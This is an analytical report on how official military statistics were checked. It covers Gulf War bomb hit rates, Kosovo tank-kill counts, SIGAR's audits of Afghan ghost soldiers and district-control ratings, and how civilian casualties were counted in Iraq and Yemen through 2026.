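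The wartime definition of a hit had some justification. Half of the recorded miss distances were under about 16 feet, and a former intelligence officer of the wing pointed out that a large bomb landing four feet from a radar is still effective. Longer misses were harder to defend as hits, and the longest was about 540 feet. The auditors excluded all 535 doubtful hits to get a minimum hit rate of about 55 percent, kept the official 80 percent as the maximum, and said the data did not allow a more exact figure. Two-thirds of the doubtful hits had a recorded miss distance, often a small one, so the true rate may well have been closer to 80 percent than to 55.

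GAO's headline figure was lower, at 41–60 percent, because it included planned strikes in which no bomb fell. Crews dropped bombs in only 75 percent of 2,271 planned strikes, mostly because of weather, so a hit rate of 55–80 percent for bombs dropped became 41–60 percent for planned strikes. The lower figure is useful to a planner who needs to know how many aircraft to send. But in the letter that opens the report, GAO called it the "bomb hit rate" and compared it with the Pentagon's 80 percent, which was unfair because the Pentagon's figure covered only bombs dropped. In its reply, the Pentagon conceded that 80 percent was exaggerated but repeated GAO's confusion, saying that two of every five bombs delivered had been on target, which understated its aircraft's accuracy.

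Manufacturers made stronger claims than the Air Force. Lockheed, which built the F-117, claimed that on the first night the aircraft hit 37 important targets and caused Iraq's air defenses to collapse. The F-117 wing's data showed hits on 21 of the 37. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed 11 of the air-defense targets and confirmed that two were completely destroyed.

Texas Instruments advertised its laser-guided bomb with the phrase "one target, one bomb", and Pentagon officials adopted it. GAO selected 20 targets that each had a single aim point. Each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. The Pentagon answered that most of these targets were hardened shelters, bunkers and bridges, which usually need more than one bomb even when the first is a direct hit, and GAO agreed.

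The number of bombs dropped can also exceed the number needed. At Tallil airfield, at least seven bombs hit one bunker, although the aircraft's video showed that the third and fourth had already done enough damage. Either the information had not reached the people ordering the next strike, or they had not understood it. A better damage assessment would have saved three bombs and spared pilots two trips over a defended airfield.

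### Weapons sites missing from the list

Of all the target categories, the air campaign seemed to have done best against Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons program. Planners listed 21 sites, and by the end of the war DIA reports indicated that strikes had destroyed 16 of them, or 76 percent. Inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency entered Iraq after the cease-fire, and by 1997 GAO could compare their findings with the list.

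The bombing had severely or moderately damaged three nuclear facilities, which the inspectors found were fewer than 15 percent of the total. The auditors described the nuclear program as virtually intact. In February 1991 the DIA had estimated that strikes had cut Iraq's capacity to produce chemical weapons and fill munitions with them by 75 percent. In April Iraq admitted to holding 10,000 nerve-gas warheads, 1,500 chemical bombs and shells, and 1,000 tons of nerve and mustard gas. It later conceded that it still had 150,000 chemical munitions.

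The estimate of factory damage may have been accurate, and the 16 sites counted as destroyed may really have been destroyed, but the list of targets was incomplete. A success rate covers only known targets, and studying images of those targets more carefully would not have revealed the missing ones. Khamisiyah, which inspectors first visited in October 1991, had held chemical weapons during the war, but planners had never listed it among these sites. Inspectors also went to most of the places that US authorities had suspected and found evidence of chemical or biological weapons at only two others, which suggests that some of the suspected places were the wrong ones.

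For several years, the inspectors could not find conclusive evidence that Iraq had made biological weapons. Iraq admitted only in mid-1995, after the inspectors confronted it with the evidence they had, that it had produced large quantities of the agents that cause botulism and anthrax. Correcting the wartime figure took four years of access to the country, while Iraq was hiding evidence.

Claims about sites that were on the list could also be misleading. The Air Force often cited the Baghdad nuclear research center, where 56 F-16s with unguided bombs had done poorly on the third day and a small force of F-117s had supposedly succeeded a few nights later. GAO found that F-117s went back on seven more nights, until the 38th day, and that the DIA's last report still suggested hitting four more points to eliminate the site completely.

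### Kosovo: four counts of the same army

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its forces leave Kosovo, a province where they were fighting and expelling ethnic Albanians. NATO had no troops in Kosovo until the 78-day campaign was over, so pilots had to find vehicles that the Yugoslav army had scattered and hidden among houses and trees. Within three months there were four counts of what the pilots had hit.

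| Count | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 10 June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | about 450 |
| Yugoslav army, 16 June | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO survey team's draft, 3 August | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| NATO, 16 September | 93 | 153 | 389 |

The Pentagon's figures were a tentative tally, produced because reporters wanted numbers. The Yugoslav count was close to what the survey team found in July, when 35 specialists traveled around Kosovo on foot and by helicopter and examined more than 400 sites. On its own, the count deserved little trust, since the general who gave it also claimed that Yugoslav forces had shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

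The right comparison for the 93 hits in NATO's September count is 26 wrecks, the 14 tanks in the draft plus 12 self-propelled guns that the team also found. Self-propelled guns look like tanks from the air, and the September count put the two together. That count also included any vehicles that the Yugoslavs could tow away and repair after a strike, while the survey could find only what they had left behind.

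Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force led the September assessment, and 200 people worked on it around the clock for nine weeks. They started from 1,955 mission reports in which crews claimed to have hit a mobile target. Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign, described the rules in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). A claim counted only if at least one source other than the crew supported it. The analysts accepted fifteen kinds of source, including cockpit video, satellite images, forward air controllers and the ground survey. They recorded a claimed hit within two nautical miles of another as a possible repeat. About half of the mission reports failed these checks.

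The Independent published the breakdown for tanks and self-propelled guns. Of 181 reported strikes, the team had found wrecks for 26 and the analysts had validated 67 from several sources. Nineteen were duplicates, 60 could not be confirmed and nine had hit decoys. The British defence secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1999) that General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, gave the results to the alliance's council on 15 September. Clark gave them to the press the next day.

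### Decoys

Yugoslav troops had put out dummy tanks and bridges, and in June *The Times* of London reported that NATO had dropped thousands of bombs on decoys. NATO's own figure was much smaller. Grant gives it as 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 percent. According to CBS News, the official explanation for the fall in the numbers between June and September was repeat hits and decoys.

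The 2 percent figure includes only decoys that somebody recognized. A dummy good enough to fool a pilot at 15,000 feet may also fool the analyst who watches the pilot's video or studies a drone image, another case of correlated errors. Someone standing beside the crater is much more likely to recognize a decoy, if fragments remain. The survey team also concluded that crews had probably reported trucks and even civilian vehicles as tanks or armored carriers, because it found many destroyed trucks and civilian vehicles at the sites of reported kills. Nobody could say how many of the 60 unconfirmed tank strikes hit decoys or trucks.

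### The dispute over the August draft

In May 2000 *Newsweek* published "The Kosovo Cover-Up" by John Barry and Evan Thomas, who had obtained the survey team's draft, which NATO had marked confidential. "The Kosovo Cover-Up" accused the Air Force of suppressing the draft and replacing its low figures with inflated ones. Stephen Aubin answered in the magazine of the Air Force Association, a private group that supports the service, and Barry then wrote a long letter to the editor. Neither Barry nor the magazine was a neutral judge, since he was defending his own article and the magazine was published by supporters of the Air Force.

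In *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air Force Magazine, 2000), Aubin argues that Barry and Thomas mistook one input for the result. The survey team's deputy leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, told him that the team's job was to investigate the equipment that remained after the strikes, not to account for successful strikes. The team reached sites four weeks to three months after the strikes, by which time the Yugoslavs had taken away whatever they could use or repair. The 26 tanks and guns still there were all beyond saving. Grant adds that the withdrawing army brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks.

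Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) includes a letter from Barry disputing this account and a reply from Aubin. Barry wrote that the Yugoslavs might well have hauled off damaged vehicles but would not have cleaned every crater, and that the team had found no debris in the craters. He added that the team had found no drag marks or transporter tracks, though Corley had told an audience in September that such marks were clearly visible. He also wrote that NATO analysts had watched perhaps 90 percent of the withdrawal and identified only a few damaged vehicles. Aubin replied that Corley had shown video of transporters carrying equipment under tarpaulins, and that anyone watching the June withdrawal could not have seen what left before it. He did not address the craters or the drag marks.

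The quality of the second sources is a more serious problem. Corley's team had validated 55 percent of the successful strikes with the crew's report and one other source. According to Barry, in just over four in ten of these, the only other source was a flash detected by a satellite's infrared sensor. A flash confirms that a bomb exploded but usually does not show what it hit. If Barry was right, more than a fifth of all the validated strikes relied on the crew's word for the target. Aubin replied that Corley regarded this group as definitive because the second source erased all doubt, but this does not explain how a flash could erase doubt about the target.

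Barry also questioned Corley's artillery figure of 389, and Aubin's reply did not address this. Pilots had claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, but NATO's own analysis center had estimated that they might have struck at most 341, fewer than Corley's figure. The survey team had ignored such positions because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that there had been guns in them. The artillery figure has the weakest support of the three September figures.

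The Air Force's case is stronger on tanks. Barry claimed that Corley's analysts could support only 77 tank kills and reached 93 by counting 16 repeat hits as separate kills at the last moment. Aubin explained that the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks, and that subtracting ten tanks that appeared in both groups gives 93. The breakdown in The Independent, with 26 wrecks and 67 others, fits Aubin's account. It also weakens the charge of a cover-up, at least for tanks, because NATO had told the press how few wrecks its team had found.

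The two men's figures for the weapons used also cannot both describe the same strikes. Barry wrote that NATO had used 956 munitions against the tanks that pilots claimed, and that only 40 of them were precision weapons. Aubin wrote that precision weapons accounted for 81.7 percent of the tank kills, which would be 76 of the 93.

It is less clear whether anyone suppressed the draft. Barry wrote that the team had expected to brief its findings around NATO until somebody stopped the briefings. Without naming a source, he quoted Clark as objecting that he could not tell the alliance's political leaders they had made a mistake after a hasty look at the ground. Aubin said that several US military bodies and GAO had copies of the draft, but Barry said that GAO did not. The September assessment used the team's data, and Clark showed some of the team's photographs, so "suppressed" seems too strong.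 However, NATO never published the survey itself, which contained the remarks on craters and misidentified vehicles.

Neither man said how many working tanks the Yugoslav army had before and after the war, which would have settled much of the argument. The 26 wrecks are a firm minimum for the number of tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed. General Michael Jackson, who led NATO's force into Kosovo, told a parliamentary committee that his troops "did not have to clear away hundreds of burned out tank hulks", but by September nobody was claiming that hundreds of tanks had been destroyed.

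### Access, wreckage, records and publication

Controlling the ground did not guarantee that anyone would inspect it. The coalition held Kuwait from the end of February 1991, and Cohen's staff were still photographing bombed shelters there in July 1992. But GAO found that in most cases the main database of damage assessments included no information from site visits or postwar updates, and the DIA had assessed only 357 of 862 strategic targets. UN inspectors could enter Iraq itself only because its government had accepted the cease-fire terms. In Kosovo, NATO troops arrived in June and the survey team in July, which was faster than in most wars but too late to find vehicles that the Yugoslav army wanted back. In 1944, Grant points out, US troops sometimes walked the battlefield hours after an air strike.

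Auditors who cannot visit the bombed sites need records detailed enough to show when a claim is wrong. The F-117's records allowed this partly by luck. No rule required the wing's analysts to add remarks to the database, but they sometimes did, and years later an auditor could find the word "dud" beside a recorded hit. When GAO tried to go back to the videos, it found that some had been lost because crews reused the tapes, while others were missing, unclear or mislabeled. The A-10's strike records were so contradictory that the auditors left the aircraft out of their comparisons, and the British government refused to let them interview British pilots. By 1999 most of the strike data was on networked computers, and Corley's team could go through nearly 2,000 claims in nine weeks. An outsider could have repeated the work from the same files, but only with a security clearance.

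Publication took the longest. The U.S. Air Force survey came out about two years after the war, with passages removed for security. GAO finished its classified report in July 1996, and declassifying about 85 percent of the secret material took another year and a request from Representative John Dingell. The Pentagon had reported a 98 percent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missile launches, which the auditors called misleading because it counted successful launches, not hits on targets. The share of missiles that hit is blacked out in the public version. The Kosovo survey reached the public only because somebody gave it to *Newsweek*. When Barry and Aubin argued over the drag marks three months later, their readers could not look up the evidence.

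## Afghanistan: an inspector general and the figures it stopped receiving

Investigators began checking the bombing claims from Iraq and Kosovo only after the fighting had stopped, but in Afghanistan Congress set up an auditor during the war. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) opened in 2008, about seven years after US forces arrived, and reported to Congress every quarter until 2025. In the spring of 2019, when SIGAR had 168 open investigations, the military told the agency that it had stopped producing one of the war's most quoted figures.

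### What SIGAR could see

The law that created SIGAR, quoted in SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019), required it to audit and investigate programs paid for with reconstruction money and to keep the secretaries of state and defense informed of problems. Congress defined reconstruction broadly. By March 2019 it had appropriated about $133 billion, and 63 percent of that had gone to the Afghan army and police, so SIGAR spent much of its time on military figures. SIGAR also worked under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which entitles inspectors general to see the existing records of the agencies they oversee but doesn't require commanders to keep a particular statistic.

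To test official claims, SIGAR sent written questions to the Pentagon and the command in Kabul every quarter and published the answers with its own comments. Its auditors also compared one set of records with another, and its staff visited sites. In early 2019 it published reports on visits to 44 health facilities in Bamyan province and eight bridges in Ghazni, all in good condition, and on a $5.2 million border police headquarters that nobody had ever used.

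The site visits were ground surveys like those NATO made in Kosovo. For the quarterly answers, SIGAR had its own interests and could choose its questions, but the command it was checking supplied the evidence. This dependence mattered much more for the size of the Afghan army than for a bridge, which SIGAR could visit.

### Soldiers who existed only on the payroll

The United States paid Afghan soldiers' salaries, so the number of soldiers determined the budget. It was also a sign of whether the Americans were building a force that could hold the country without them. But some of the soldiers, known as ghost soldiers, existed only on paper, and somebody else collected their pay. Where soldiers had no bank accounts, officials called trusted agents drew the cash and were supposed to hand it out, so they had a chance to keep some of it.

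Stars and Stripes (2015) reported that SIGAR's auditors visited army units in Herat province in April 2014 and found an attendance roster with check marks instead of signatures, apparently all made by one person. In some commands, up to a third of a unit's supposed strength was missing during the visit. Some soldiers could not produce identity cards, and others had no personnel records. The visit showed that the roster was not evidence of who was there, but it could not show how many soldiers were invented, because a soldier absent on one day may be on leave or on patrol.

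SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015) recommended that soldiers sign in and out every day with identification numbers while someone from outside the unit watched, and that the Afghan ministry be using a working electronic system by April 2017. Observed sign-in would have produced a verified count at every barracks, but it needed observers on site, and most US troops had left the field. SIGAR told Congress in 2015 that American officials were relying more and more on data produced by the Afghan government, and that neither government truly knew how many soldiers and police were available for duty.

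In 2016 SIGAR wrote to the Pentagon about much larger discrepancies, which the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog warns of massive taxpayer waste for Afghan ‘ghost’ soldiers* summarized. The US command put the Afghan forces at almost 320,000, while Afghan officials put the real number at about 120,000 fighters. When he asked for help, a police chief in Helmand province said that half of the 26,000 personnel there, or 13,000, "did not exist physically." But according to SIGAR's *Inquiry Letter* (2016), the province's governor had spoken of finding at least 400 ghost soldiers and removing them from the list. The two figures measure different things, since the police chief's probably included deserters and men who stayed in their bases. The 120,000 may have left out clerks and mechanics, so although SIGAR had good reason to reject the official number, it had no reliable one to replace it.

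### A pay system fed by hand

The Pentagon preferred the electronic remedy. In March 2016 it hired Netlinks, a technology firm in Virginia, to build the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, and by June 2021 it had spent $64.8 million on it. The design was sensible because a commander would need a real person to enroll for each name he added to the payroll. A recruit would give biometric data, such as fingerprints, and receive a unique number. The pay system would check that number against the Afghan biometric database, assign the recruit to an authorized position, and use his unit's attendance record to calculate his pay.

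The link between the two databases never worked. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019) describes how Afghan and contractor staff instead traveled to bases and wrote soldiers' details on paper forms. Four to six weeks later, ministry employees in Kabul typed the details into the old personnel system and then transferred the records to the new one. The old system accepted a date of birth made of question marks, and the auditors confirmed that the pay system had accepted a fake biometric number. American officials had access to both databases and could have compared them, but told the auditors that they did not review the records. Meanwhile, the officer who monitored the contract was reporting that the contractor was building and testing the link.

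SIGAR returned to the subject in SIGAR's *DOD’S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), which covers October 2018 to May 2021.

| Safeguard the contract required | What SIGAR found |
|---|---|
| A link to the biometric database | No link when the Afghan government fell in August 2021 |
| Detection of duplicate identity numbers | 7,100 duplicates and 1,009 invalid numbers, such as "X" or "0", in 175,195 records |
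| Payment only for authorized positions | 104 of the 750 units in the July 2019 payroll report were not on the official list |
| Payroll calculated by the system | $191.9 million in salaries calculated outside it |

The records listed two soldiers as born in 1900 and one as joining the army in 2050. SIGAR also compared a week of pay records from February 2021 with the biometric database and found 7,714 numbers that were not in the database. The United States had paid at least $11.3 million to the people listed under those numbers.

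SIGAR questioned $232 million in all, but this is not an estimate of money paid to ghost soldiers. In November 2019, for example, the American command paid $87.8 million for two months' salaries, a sum it calculated by multiplying an average wage by 180,000, the number of soldiers it expected the system to contain. Most of those soldiers may well have been real, but the command was not using the system it had bought to count them. The Pentagon told SIGAR this was because the Afghans had not finished entering their personnel.

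For April 2019 the system produced two headcounts. A report the Americans used to estimate costs showed 74,560 soldiers eligible for pay, while the file Afghan banks used to pay salaries listed 181,384. Both used the same attendance data, and the command sent more money than either supported. Pentagon officials attributed such gaps to routine staffing changes, which seems a weak explanation for a difference of more than 100,000 people. They also said the Afghan finance ministry could alter the bank files without the Americans noticing, as long as the totals stayed the same.

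These were all faults in the software or its management, and a better contractor might have fixed them. The attendance data were a harder problem. Afghan personnel officers typed in who had been present, just as somebody in Herat had filled in the check marks. A working biometric link would have blocked invented soldiers, who have no fingerprints, but not real soldiers who enrolled and then deserted or died, if their commanders kept marking them present. The new system therefore carried over the old error in records that looked more precise.

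As with the body counts in Vietnam, software could have flagged suspicious patterns, such as units whose attendance never varied, but a commander could have avoided this by entering a few plausible absences.

The effort to build the system did improve the figures. Task & Purpose reported that a purge of the rolls in 2019 removed 42,000 soldiers who did not exist, about a tenth of the force. The useful part was probably the inventory, in which people visited bases and recorded who turned up. When the pandemic halted these visits in 2020, the Pentagon said it could no longer make sure the data were accurate. SIGAR's auditors had gone to Herat in 2014, but they did all the work for the 2022 report in Arlington, Virginia, using files the Pentagon sent them. They could prove that the files contradicted one another, but could not determine how many soldiers were in the barracks.

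### How the district ratings ended

The military stopped producing its figures for territory. From late 2015, Resolute Support, the US-commanded NATO mission that advised the Afghan forces, had rated the country's 407 districts. Stars and Stripes describes the result as a quarterly count of the districts, people and land under government control or influence, under insurgent control or influence, or contested. The government's share of districts fell from 72 percent in November 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018, according to KUOW.

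The ratings were judgments, like the hamlet grades in Vietnam, and they came to rely more on opinion over time. In May 2017 the mission told SIGAR that it was improving the method by basing the ratings on the informed opinions of its regional commanders. Each commander had dozens of districts to consider, and they had reason to be generous because they were responsible for the areas they rated. Even so, the figures stayed flat from that month until the last assessment, on 22 October 2018.

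In November 2017 General John Nicholson, who then led the mission, called government control of the population the "most telling" measure of success, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2019). He wanted the government to control 80 percent by the end of 2019. In March 2019, under his successor, General Scott Miller, the mission told SIGAR that it had stopped assessing control because the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander. It added that no other product or meeting in the command supplied district-level data on control.

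The military's case was reasonable in parts. The Pentagon told SIGAR in January 2019 that the ratings were somewhat subjective and did not show whether its strategy was working. By then the US was negotiating with the Taliban, the main insurgent group, and wanted a settlement rather than control of more districts. But the mission's own choice had made the ratings more subjective. The explanation also fits badly with the mission's use of the district figures later that month, when it cited their lack of change to support its view that the war was a stalemate, which it considered necessary for a settlement. The decision spared the command from reporting at the end of 2019 on a target it would probably have missed, but nothing SIGAR published shows that this was the motive.

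SIGAR answered that it had reported the ratings' limitations itself. It still considered them useful because they were the command's only unclassified figures that consistently tracked changes on the ground. Since October 2017 the command had classified or restricted many other figures that SIGAR used to publish, including Afghan casualty totals, the strength of individual army corps and assessments of unit performance, in some cases because the Afghan government wanted them withheld. SIGAR put those figures in a classified annex, so members of Congress could still see them and a later request might make them public. Once the command stopped producing the ratings, there were no new ones to put in the annex or declassify later.

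SIGAR turned to substitutes. The mission still reported enemy attacks, which numbered 22,669 in 2018, and their monthly average rose 19 percent the following winter. SIGAR added figures from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which compiles incidents from media reports. For the winter months, ACLED recorded 39 percent more incidents than a year earlier. Eight of the ten provinces ACLED ranked most violent were also among the mission's ten. The substitutes were better evidence in one respect, because the two sources had different methods and weaknesses. Afghan units did not always report attacks that hurt nobody, and reporters could not reach every district.

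But both sources counted violence, not control. A district can be quiet because either the government or the Taliban holds it firmly. Heather Robinson said on SIGAR's podcast that it was harder to give a clear picture of the battlefield without the ratings.

The end of the ratings in 2019 supports the idea that an auditor can stay open and lose its evidence, although what SIGAR lost was only an indicator. It had never had ground truth about who controlled the districts, only commanders' opinions, and it had no staff who could visit 407 districts to test them. The opinions were still useful, because if officers with a reason to be optimistic report that control is shrinking, the trend is probably real. Readers in Washington could follow that trend every quarter.

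### The Afghanistan Papers

Between 2014 and 2018, SIGAR's staff also interviewed more than 400 American officials and others for a series of reports on the lessons of the war. SIGAR fought to keep the notes and transcripts from the public, but *The Washington Post* sued to obtain them and published them on 9 December 2019 as the "Afghanistan Papers". Task & Purpose reported that the legal fight had lasted three years, that SIGAR had argued the public had no right to the documents, and that it had promised most of the interviewees anonymity.

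Several of the people interviewed said officials distorted statistics. Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised US commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, said "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". According to The Washington Post, he added that the surveys were totally unreliable but reinforced the belief that everything the Americans were doing was right. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* (Lee, 2019) quotes another official who called the office that made the assessments "more of a PR shop".

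The Pentagon rejected the charge. Its chief spokesman, Jonathan Hoffman, said the interviews gave people's views, years later, of what they might have believed at the time (*Pentagon Pushes Back on Report that Military Lied About Progress in Afghanistan*, 2019). A department spokesman said in a written statement that there had been "no intent" to mislead and that regular reports to Congress described the difficulties (*FOIA reveals how US government misled public on Afghanistan war*, The Christian Science Monitor). General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the idea of a coordinated lie "more than a bit of a stretch" (The Washington Times, 2019).

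Hindsight may distort a judgment such as "we were losing", but it is less likely to have distorted Crowley's August 2016 statement, because he was describing what people had done to the data two or three years earlier. His claim still cannot be literally true of every figure. The published district ratings, which began after he had left that post, showed the government losing ground, and the Pentagon's reports to Congress did describe payroll fraud. The interviews are also only testimony, and don't include the original and altered versions of a statistic, which would prove that data had been changed.

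These accounts are most useful alongside the other evidence. SIGAR's audits showed that troop numbers were wrong but seldom explained why anyone had accepted them. Crowley and others gave a plausible reason, that headquarters wanted figures showing progress. The public waited more than three years for Crowley's account, in this case because of SIGAR rather than the military.

### After the Afghan army collapsed

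The Afghan army collapsed in August 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul. SIGAR stayed open to account for the money and to track the aid that the US still sent. Its 2022 audit of salaries made no recommendations because there were no more salaries to pay. SIGAR could not verify several of the Pentagon's replies. Officials said they had compared the pay and biometric records by hand every month and removed more than 20,000 people, but they supplied no documents and told SIGAR that both databases had been destroyed during the withdrawal.

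SIGAR issued its 68th and last quarterly report on 30 July 2025, according to RFE/RL's *After Key Report On Afghanistan, State Department Says Taliban Was Keeping Aid*. Its final report followed on 3 December. The main finding, according to The Media Line's *SIGAR Watchdog Final Report*, was 1,327 cases of waste, fraud and abuse worth between $26 billion and $29.2 billion, a little under a fifth of the roughly $148 billion that Congress appropriated. The defense authorization act for 2025 required the final report and set the office's closing date, according to Lawfare. An earlier defense authorization act had created the office.

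SIGAR shut down on 31 January 2026, almost seven years after it stopped receiving the district ratings. Its website is no longer active, but the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, has posted the final report and a collection of the interviews to preserve them. Repeating the comparison of pay and biometric records would require the one week of data from February 2021 that the Pentagon gave the auditors, and that data may no longer exist.

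## Civilian casualty counts: from site visits to an AI assistant

SIGAR depended on the military for most of its figures in Afghanistan, but two reporters, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, collected their own in northern Iraq. Since 2014 a US-led coalition had been bombing the Islamic State, a jihadist group that held much of northern Iraq and Syria. The coalition published counts of the civilians it had killed, but it had few people near the places it bombed and relied mostly on aircraft video and strike logs. Khan and Gopal visited those places and published their findings in "The Uncounted", a November 2017 article in *The New York Times Magazine*. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to count civilian casualties better and planned an office to help. The office lost most of its staff in 2025, while it was developing an AI assistant.

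### One strike in five

Between April 2016 and June 2017, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes, soon after Iraqi forces had retaken the area. To work out a rate, they chose three areas that the Islamic State had controlled, in Qaiyara, Shura and eastern Mosul, and tried to find every airstrike in each. They found 103. This method avoided a common bias. Reporters usually hear about a strike when somebody has died in it, so a list built from their reports would overstate the rate.

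At each site, the reporters examined the wreckage and interviewed survivors, neighbors and local officials. They then gave the coordinates and approximate dates of all 103 strikes to Air Force analysts at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar, who compared them with the strike logs. The reporters needed this comparison because Iraqi aircraft were also bombing the region.

| Strikes | Number | Killed civilians | Share |
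|---|---|---|---|
| Probably the coalition's, according to its analysts | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Within 600 meters of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| All coalition strikes in Iraq, by the coalition's own count | more than 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% |

The six deadly strikes in the narrowest group killed at least 21 civilians. The reporters found that one strike in five killed civilians, 31 times the coalition's own rate of about one in 157.

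That multiple is uncertain. With six deadly strikes in 30, the true rate could be from about 8 to 39 percent. The three areas were also not a random sample of the campaign, and strikes on trenches or desert oil equipment presumably killed fewer civilians than strikes on towns, so one in five is probably too high for Iraq as a whole. But even 8 percent is about 12 times the official rate, and the choice of areas is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

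### What the logs and the video left out

When coalition staff looked into allegations of civilian deaths, they started from the log. The most common reason they gave for dismissing an allegation was that the log showed no strike at that place and time. Analysts told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had probably not hit a water facility in Qaiyara, because the nearest strike on record was 600 meters away. The reporters then found a video the coalition had put online that showed a direct hit on the facility.

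Video had a different weakness, because an overhead camera shows only the roof. People asleep or hiding indoors don't appear before the strike or, if the roof falls on them, after it. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighboring houses in Mosul that it had identified as an Islamic State car-bomb facility, and it posted the footage. The bombs killed the wife, daughter, brother and nephew of Basim Razzo, who lived in one of the houses and survived. Analysts had watched the houses by drone without recognizing them as family homes. Anyone who later reviewed the same footage, believing it showed a car-bomb facility, would have had little reason to add four civilians to the count. The reviewer's error would have been correlated with the analysts', and correcting it required someone who knew who lived there.

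In December 2021, *The New York Times* published Khan's study of the military's assessments of more than 1,300 allegations. Military investigators had hardly ever visited a site or spoken to a survivor.

The British monitoring group Airwars collects local news, social media posts and families' accounts of each alleged strike and grades how reliable the reporting is. For the war in Iraq and Syria, it estimated at least 8,300 civilian deaths, while the coalition accepted 1,417. Local reports can be propaganda or blame the wrong air force, so the higher figure may be wrong. But Khan and Gopal's site visits give an independent reason to think the coalition's figure was much too low.

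### The 2022 action plan and its center

In January 2022 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan followed in August, with 11 objectives divided into 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. It required commands to study the civilians around their targets, train staff to avoid misidentifying targets and assess reports of harm in a standard way. It also called for a single database of incidents, which might have helped with gaps like those Khan and Gopal found.

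The plan created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an Army office that advises commands and trains their staff. Congress wrote the center into law, and by January 2025 it had about 40 people. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), Central Command told a workshop in November 2024 about its first interview under the new arrangements with a person harmed in US operations. The center had helped it assess whether the person was a civilian and find aid groups that could make contact. This modest step came seven years after "The Uncounted" and brought a survivor's testimony into the military's own process.

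### The inspector general's report of May 2026

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) spent a year evaluating the plan (report DOWIG-2026-084). By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed four, although an appendix to the report lists six and five. The database was on track to open that October.

In February the department's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed abolishing the center or cutting it sharply. The Army also wanted to drop the whole plan and the department's policy on civilian harm. As of April 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision, but the committee running the plan had already stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for the database, and many of the specialists had left their posts. None of the 11 objectives was complete at the September 2025 deadline.

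The cuts were one of several causes. Hiring had been slow from the start, and the committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, in the plan's final year. Without the cuts, the program would probably still have finished late, but it would have had a database.

Federal law still requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties, comply with it, and run the center. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, and noted that the database was supposed to serve three of the center's nine purposes under the law. It recommended a compliance plan that specified the people and tools required.

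The Under Secretary for Policy agreed only in part. He replied that the department had appointed the senior official the law calls for, that the center still had full-time staff, and that reviews of the center and the policy were under way. He saw no need for a compliance plan. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance, and left the recommendation unresolved. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, disputed several findings, including the one that no objective was complete, but offered no new evidence.

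The department's defense is weak on substance, because an office can be open and still be too small to do the tasks the law lists. But the law doesn't say how many people should do them, which gives the department room to argue.

Wes Bryant, who led the center's harm assessments until the department forced him out in 2025, complained that the inspector general had been too mild. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), he believes that the Pentagon kept a remnant of the program mainly so it could claim to be following the law, and that the center had little or no influence on operations. Bryant has a personal grievance, but a defense official still in his job told The Intercept that he agreed with Bryant.

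The inspector general's staff checked whether offices had carried out the actions on a list. They did not count casualties, so they could not say whether the cuts had led to more deaths. The report's warning that the cuts increase the risk of civilian casualties comes from Joint Staff and command officials, some of whom had lost staff in the cuts.

Officials in the policy office refused to let the inspector general's staff watch a committee meeting or open the software tool that tracked the plan's progress. They said the tool's data were too poor to be useful. The Joint Staff said it had verified the progress that commands reported, but the inspector general could not confirm this without the tool.

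### Yemen: 153 deaths accepted without a site visit

From March to May 2025, US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), released that August, the Department of War accepted that three of the strikes had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Because the area was contested, the investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses. They used US intelligence, imagery and public sources to judge whether civilian casualties were "more likely than not".

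The military's figures were close to outside counts for strikes it had finished assessing. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the monitors had referred all three strikes to the military. For a strike on the capital, Sanaa, the military accepted five deaths, while Airwars had initially found three or four. For the port of Ras Isa, it accepted 80, compared with Airwars' count of at least 84. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that both counts are right, because Airwars also relies on public sources and the two sides may have been using some of the same posts and news reports.

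The larger gap came from incidents that the military had not finished assessing. Airwars found at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents. In February 2026, nine months after the campaign ended, Central Command was still examining 15 reports from nongovernmental groups. An official told The Intercept (2026) that this backlog was a bad sign for the war in Iran, where the US had begun bombing that month. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

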